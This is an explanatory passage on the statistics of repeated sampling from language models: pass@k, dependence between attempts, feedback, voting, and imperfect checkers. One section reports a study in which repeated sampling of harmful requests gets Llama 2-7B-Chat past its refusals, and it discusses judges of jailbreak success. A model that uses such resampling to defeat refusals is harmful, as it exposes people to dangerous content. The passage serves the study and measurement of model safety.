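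Real dependence means that attempts at the same problem influence one another or share some hidden influence. *When More Sampling Hurts* separates the two effects. Write ρ_b for the correlation that comes from unequal difficulty and ρ_w for the correlation between attempts at one problem. Over the whole set, two attempts at the same problem then have the correlation

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b) × ρ_w

In the example, ρ_b is 0.64 and ρ_w is 0. For Llama-3 on GSM8K and MATH, the paper estimates ρ_b at 0.41 to 0.61 from Brown and colleagues' samples. It estimates ρ_w from five separate runs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with 256 attempts per problem per run. If the attempts in a run shared a hidden influence, a problem's success rate would vary between runs more than chance would produce. The excess variation was tiny, with ρ_w at about 0.0007. For a problem with p = 0.27, this is a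 shift of about one percentage point from run to run.

Independence is therefore a very good approximation for ordinary repeated sampling, at least with this small model. The estimate is less informative about the hardest problems, because they contribute almost nothing to the average and a shift far smaller than one percentage point would matter a great deal for a problem with p = 0.0001.

### Retrying within one conversation

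Deterministic (greedy) decoding produces the most extreme dependence, because the model gives the same answer every time. Pass@k then equals pass@1 for every k.

Attempts that share a conversation can show a milder version of this effect. Suppose the model picks one of two approaches at the start of each conversation, with equal probability, and keeps using it. One approach succeeds 20% of the time per attempt and the other never does. An attempt in a new conversation then has p = 0.1, so 20 attempts in separate conversations succeed at least once 88% of the time. Twenty attempts in one conversation succeed at least once only 49% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%.

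In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared fresh attempts with chains of up to eight attempts, in which the model was given either its last answer or all its earlier ones. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 30 contest mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. Fresh attempts did better, and the gap remained, and sometimes grew, when a perfect checker picked the best answer from each chain, which amounts to measuring pass@k.

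Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 77.8% of the programming problems within eight fresh attempts whether or not Gu and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each one, so longer prompts were not the cause. Copying is a more likely cause, since the answers within a chain resembled one another more than fresh answers did, and some were identical. The model also reasoned much less when it could see earlier answers.

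A model that sees its earlier answers doesn't necessarily copy them. In a path-finding task in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), separate requests stopped producing new paths after 11 distinct ones, while requests for several different paths in one reply produced new ones. The experiment counted distinct paths, and a new path only helps pass@k if it leads to a correct answer.

### Learning from earlier failures

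Feedback can make later attempts better than the first. If p is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second and so on up to 10% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success is 43%, compared with 9.6% if p stays at 1%. When p rises like this, the failure rate on a single problem falls faster than exponentially.

A rise in the expected number of newly solved problems from one attempt to the next is a sign of such learning. With independent attempts, this number can only fall, because the easy problems tend to be solved first.

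*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models five attempts at each task, either fresh or with feedback after each failure. On 28 tasks that required specialised knowledge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7% with fresh attempts and 50% with feedback. In the full set of 30 tasks, successive attempts with feedback solved 0, 5, 3, 6 and 1 new tasks. If the attempts had been independent, there would have been at most a 3% chance that none of the five tasks solved in the first two attempts was solved on the first.

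The feedback in that comparison was generous, because the critic could see the grading criteria. Yen and colleagues also measured how many of the requirements missed on the first attempt five models later fixed:

| What the model received | Missed requirements later fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
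| Criticism from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

On these tasks, telling a model that it had failed was no better than starting afresh. In programming, the effect of this feedback depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 percentage points above its pass@5 when told only that it had failed, but the same feedback changed the results of two weaker models by at most 3.3 points. One of them, Qwen3 Coder Flash, resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions across the programming runs.

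The gain from fresh attempts is also a poor predictor of how much a model will gain from feedback. Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the gain from four more fresh attempts and the gain from four rounds of feedback. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.47 to 0.31, but it suggests that a curve fitted to independent attempts is unlikely to forecast what an adaptive attacker could do.

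Gu and colleagues' chains also improved when the feedback was good enough. With error messages from every test, including the hidden ones, they caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one distilled model, but not for a smaller one.

Those experiments stop at five or eight attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) tests many more, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base on contest mathematics. It compares fresh attempts with pairs in which the second attempt follows a failed first one. The pairs reached the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer answers, though fresh attempts did slightly better when the number of answers was very small. On a power law with b = 0.3, 1.7 times as many attempts would cut the failure rate by only about 15%.

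### More varied samples

Duplicate answers don't by themselves show that draws are dependent, because independent draws also repeat when a model strongly favours a few answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 58% were duplicates at a low temperature and 83% after reinforcement learning. Favouring fewer answers changes p, but the draws remain independent. It can raise pass@1 while making some problems harder to solve by repeated sampling, and the advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning did shrink as k grew.

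The same interpretation fits the results of *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026). Doubling the number of independent attempts from 32 to 64 per theorem produced no new proofs, while varied proof outlines kept producing them. The remaining theorems probably had very low success rates under the standard prompt, and some of the outlines raised those rates.

Training for variety can lower pass@1. The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) raised pass@100 on programming problems by 2.8 to 21.5 percentage points for the six least varied models, but lowered pass@1 on every dataset. Selecting solutions only for variety may not help at all. When *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) selected ten GSM8K solutions this way, average accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and pass@10 from 92.5% to 91.5%.

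### Choosing one answer from many

Coverage is only an upper limit on how often a user who wants one answer gets a correct one, even if coverage follows the theory exactly. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer to mathematics problems: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose by over 15 percentage points between 100 and 10,000 attempts, but the largest improvement among the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

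*When More Sampling Hurts*, from June 2026, explains why voting stops improving as k grows. The vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct.

| Model and problems | Attempts per problem | Coverage | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
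| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH | 256 | 88% | 45% |

In the last row, the results of the vote had nearly stopped changing by 64 attempts. The correct answer appeared in more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems, but it won the vote on 45% because the wrong attempts were often split among different answers.

On a single problem, more attempts can make the vote worse. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and a different wrong answer on each remaining attempt. A vote among 100 attempts is right about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never, although coverage is practically 100% in both cases. The paper proves that this happens whenever the most common answer is wrong. Its measured averages level off and do not clearly fall, so the "hurts" in the title describes individual problems better than it describes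 these benchmarks.

A reward model can do better than a vote if it identifies rare correct answers, and a perfect one would raise accuracy to the level of coverage. Forecasting the accuracy of the chosen answer may require modelling the selector's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used a pilot of 32 attempts to forecast results for up to 8,192 attempts on MATH and CodeContests. With a simulated imperfect checker, a power law's forecasts of the chosen answer's accuracy were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for a model that allowed for the checker's errors. For coverage, the power law was slightly better, at 2.6 points against 3.3.

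### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Repetition gives a checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed attempts, independently each time, and never misses a success. An attempt gets past without a "success" label only if it fails and the judge also rejects it, so for each request

apparent failure rate = (1 − p)^k × (1 − f)^k

If every attempt is wrong and the checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability f, the apparent success rate after k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.001 and k = 1,000, it is 63%. The table adds a case with real successes, using the earlier beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 20.

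| Attempts per request | Apparent success when p = 0 for every request | True success, beta distribution | Apparent success, beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 46.8% | 51.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 74.9% | 90.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 88.7% | over 99.9% |

The judge's errors have little effect while k is well below 1/f, but at larger k they determine the result. They also turn a power law into an exponential, as they probably did in some of Biroli's data.

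The 63% is a worst case for an average f of 0.001, because it assumes the judge is equally unreliable on every request. If all the errors fall on one request in 100, where f is 0.1, apparent success stays at 1%. But ordinary validation will not show which case applies. To keep false successes at about 1% with 1,000 attempts per request, f must be about 0.00001 if it is the same for every request. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failed answers with no wrong acceptances. Reading the accepted answers takes far less work, because an f of 0.001 produces only about one wrong acceptance per request in 1,000 attempts.

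In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in October how much the check can matter. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with no jailbreak and at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one attempt per request, all three of their checks had given a success rate of 0%.

| Check | Requests with an apparent success in 100 attempts |
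|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the reply is | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because if about 4% of the replies to each request lacked a listed phrase, fewer than one request in 50 would be expected to get no such reply in 100 attempts. Some of the replies that passed were also incoherent text containing words from the request.

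The stricter figures still suggest that much of the rise from 0% was real and that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. But they are rough, because Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once on one small, old model, did not validate the Qwen3 judge, and based the manual figure on subjective judgement. Which judge was stricter also varied. In 150 cases of one attack in their main tests, the classifier found no successes, while the Qwen3 judge found 56.

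In programming, false positives can limit what a user gains from any sampling budget. If a user samples until a program passes the available tests, the accepted program is correct with probability p/(p + g), where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and g is the chance that it is wrong but passes. This probability is the same however many attempts it took. With g = 0.01, it is 97% for a problem with p = 0.3 and 9% for one with p = 0.001. As k grows, more of the newly "solved" problems are hard ones, so a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong.

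Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern by rechecking accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

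Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 CodeContests problems through the official tests, and for 35 of the problems at least one solution failed. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers, the effect at low p is about the same as halving the number of attempts. In the beta example, measured success at 1,000 attempts would be about 68% instead of 75%, with the same exponent.

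### Which errors make a forecast too high or too low

Suppose someone fits a difficulty distribution to fresh attempts and uses it to forecast how often a model will really succeed.

| Departure from the assumptions | Forecast of real success |
|---|---|
| Users retry in one conversation and the model copies its earlier answers | Too high |
| Useful feedback, or an attacker who adapts, improves later attempts | Too low |
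| The user receives one answer chosen by a vote or an imperfect scorer | Too high |
| The checker accepts wrong answers | Too high |
| The checker rejects correct answers | Too low |

A forecast from random samples is too high for a system that uses deterministic decoding, because that system gives the same answer every time. Testing with deterministic decoding shows no gain from repetition, so the resulting forecast is too low for a system that samples randomly.

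False positives can also make a forecast look too low when it is too high. With 100 attempts per request, an f of 0.001 is barely visible, and a beta fit will probably extend the left tail below it. By 1,000 attempts, enough false successes have accumulated to push the judge's count above the forecast, even if the forecast already exceeds the true rate. This might be one reason why SABER's forecasts for 1,000 attempts were usually too low, since its developers compared them with labels from the same automated judges.
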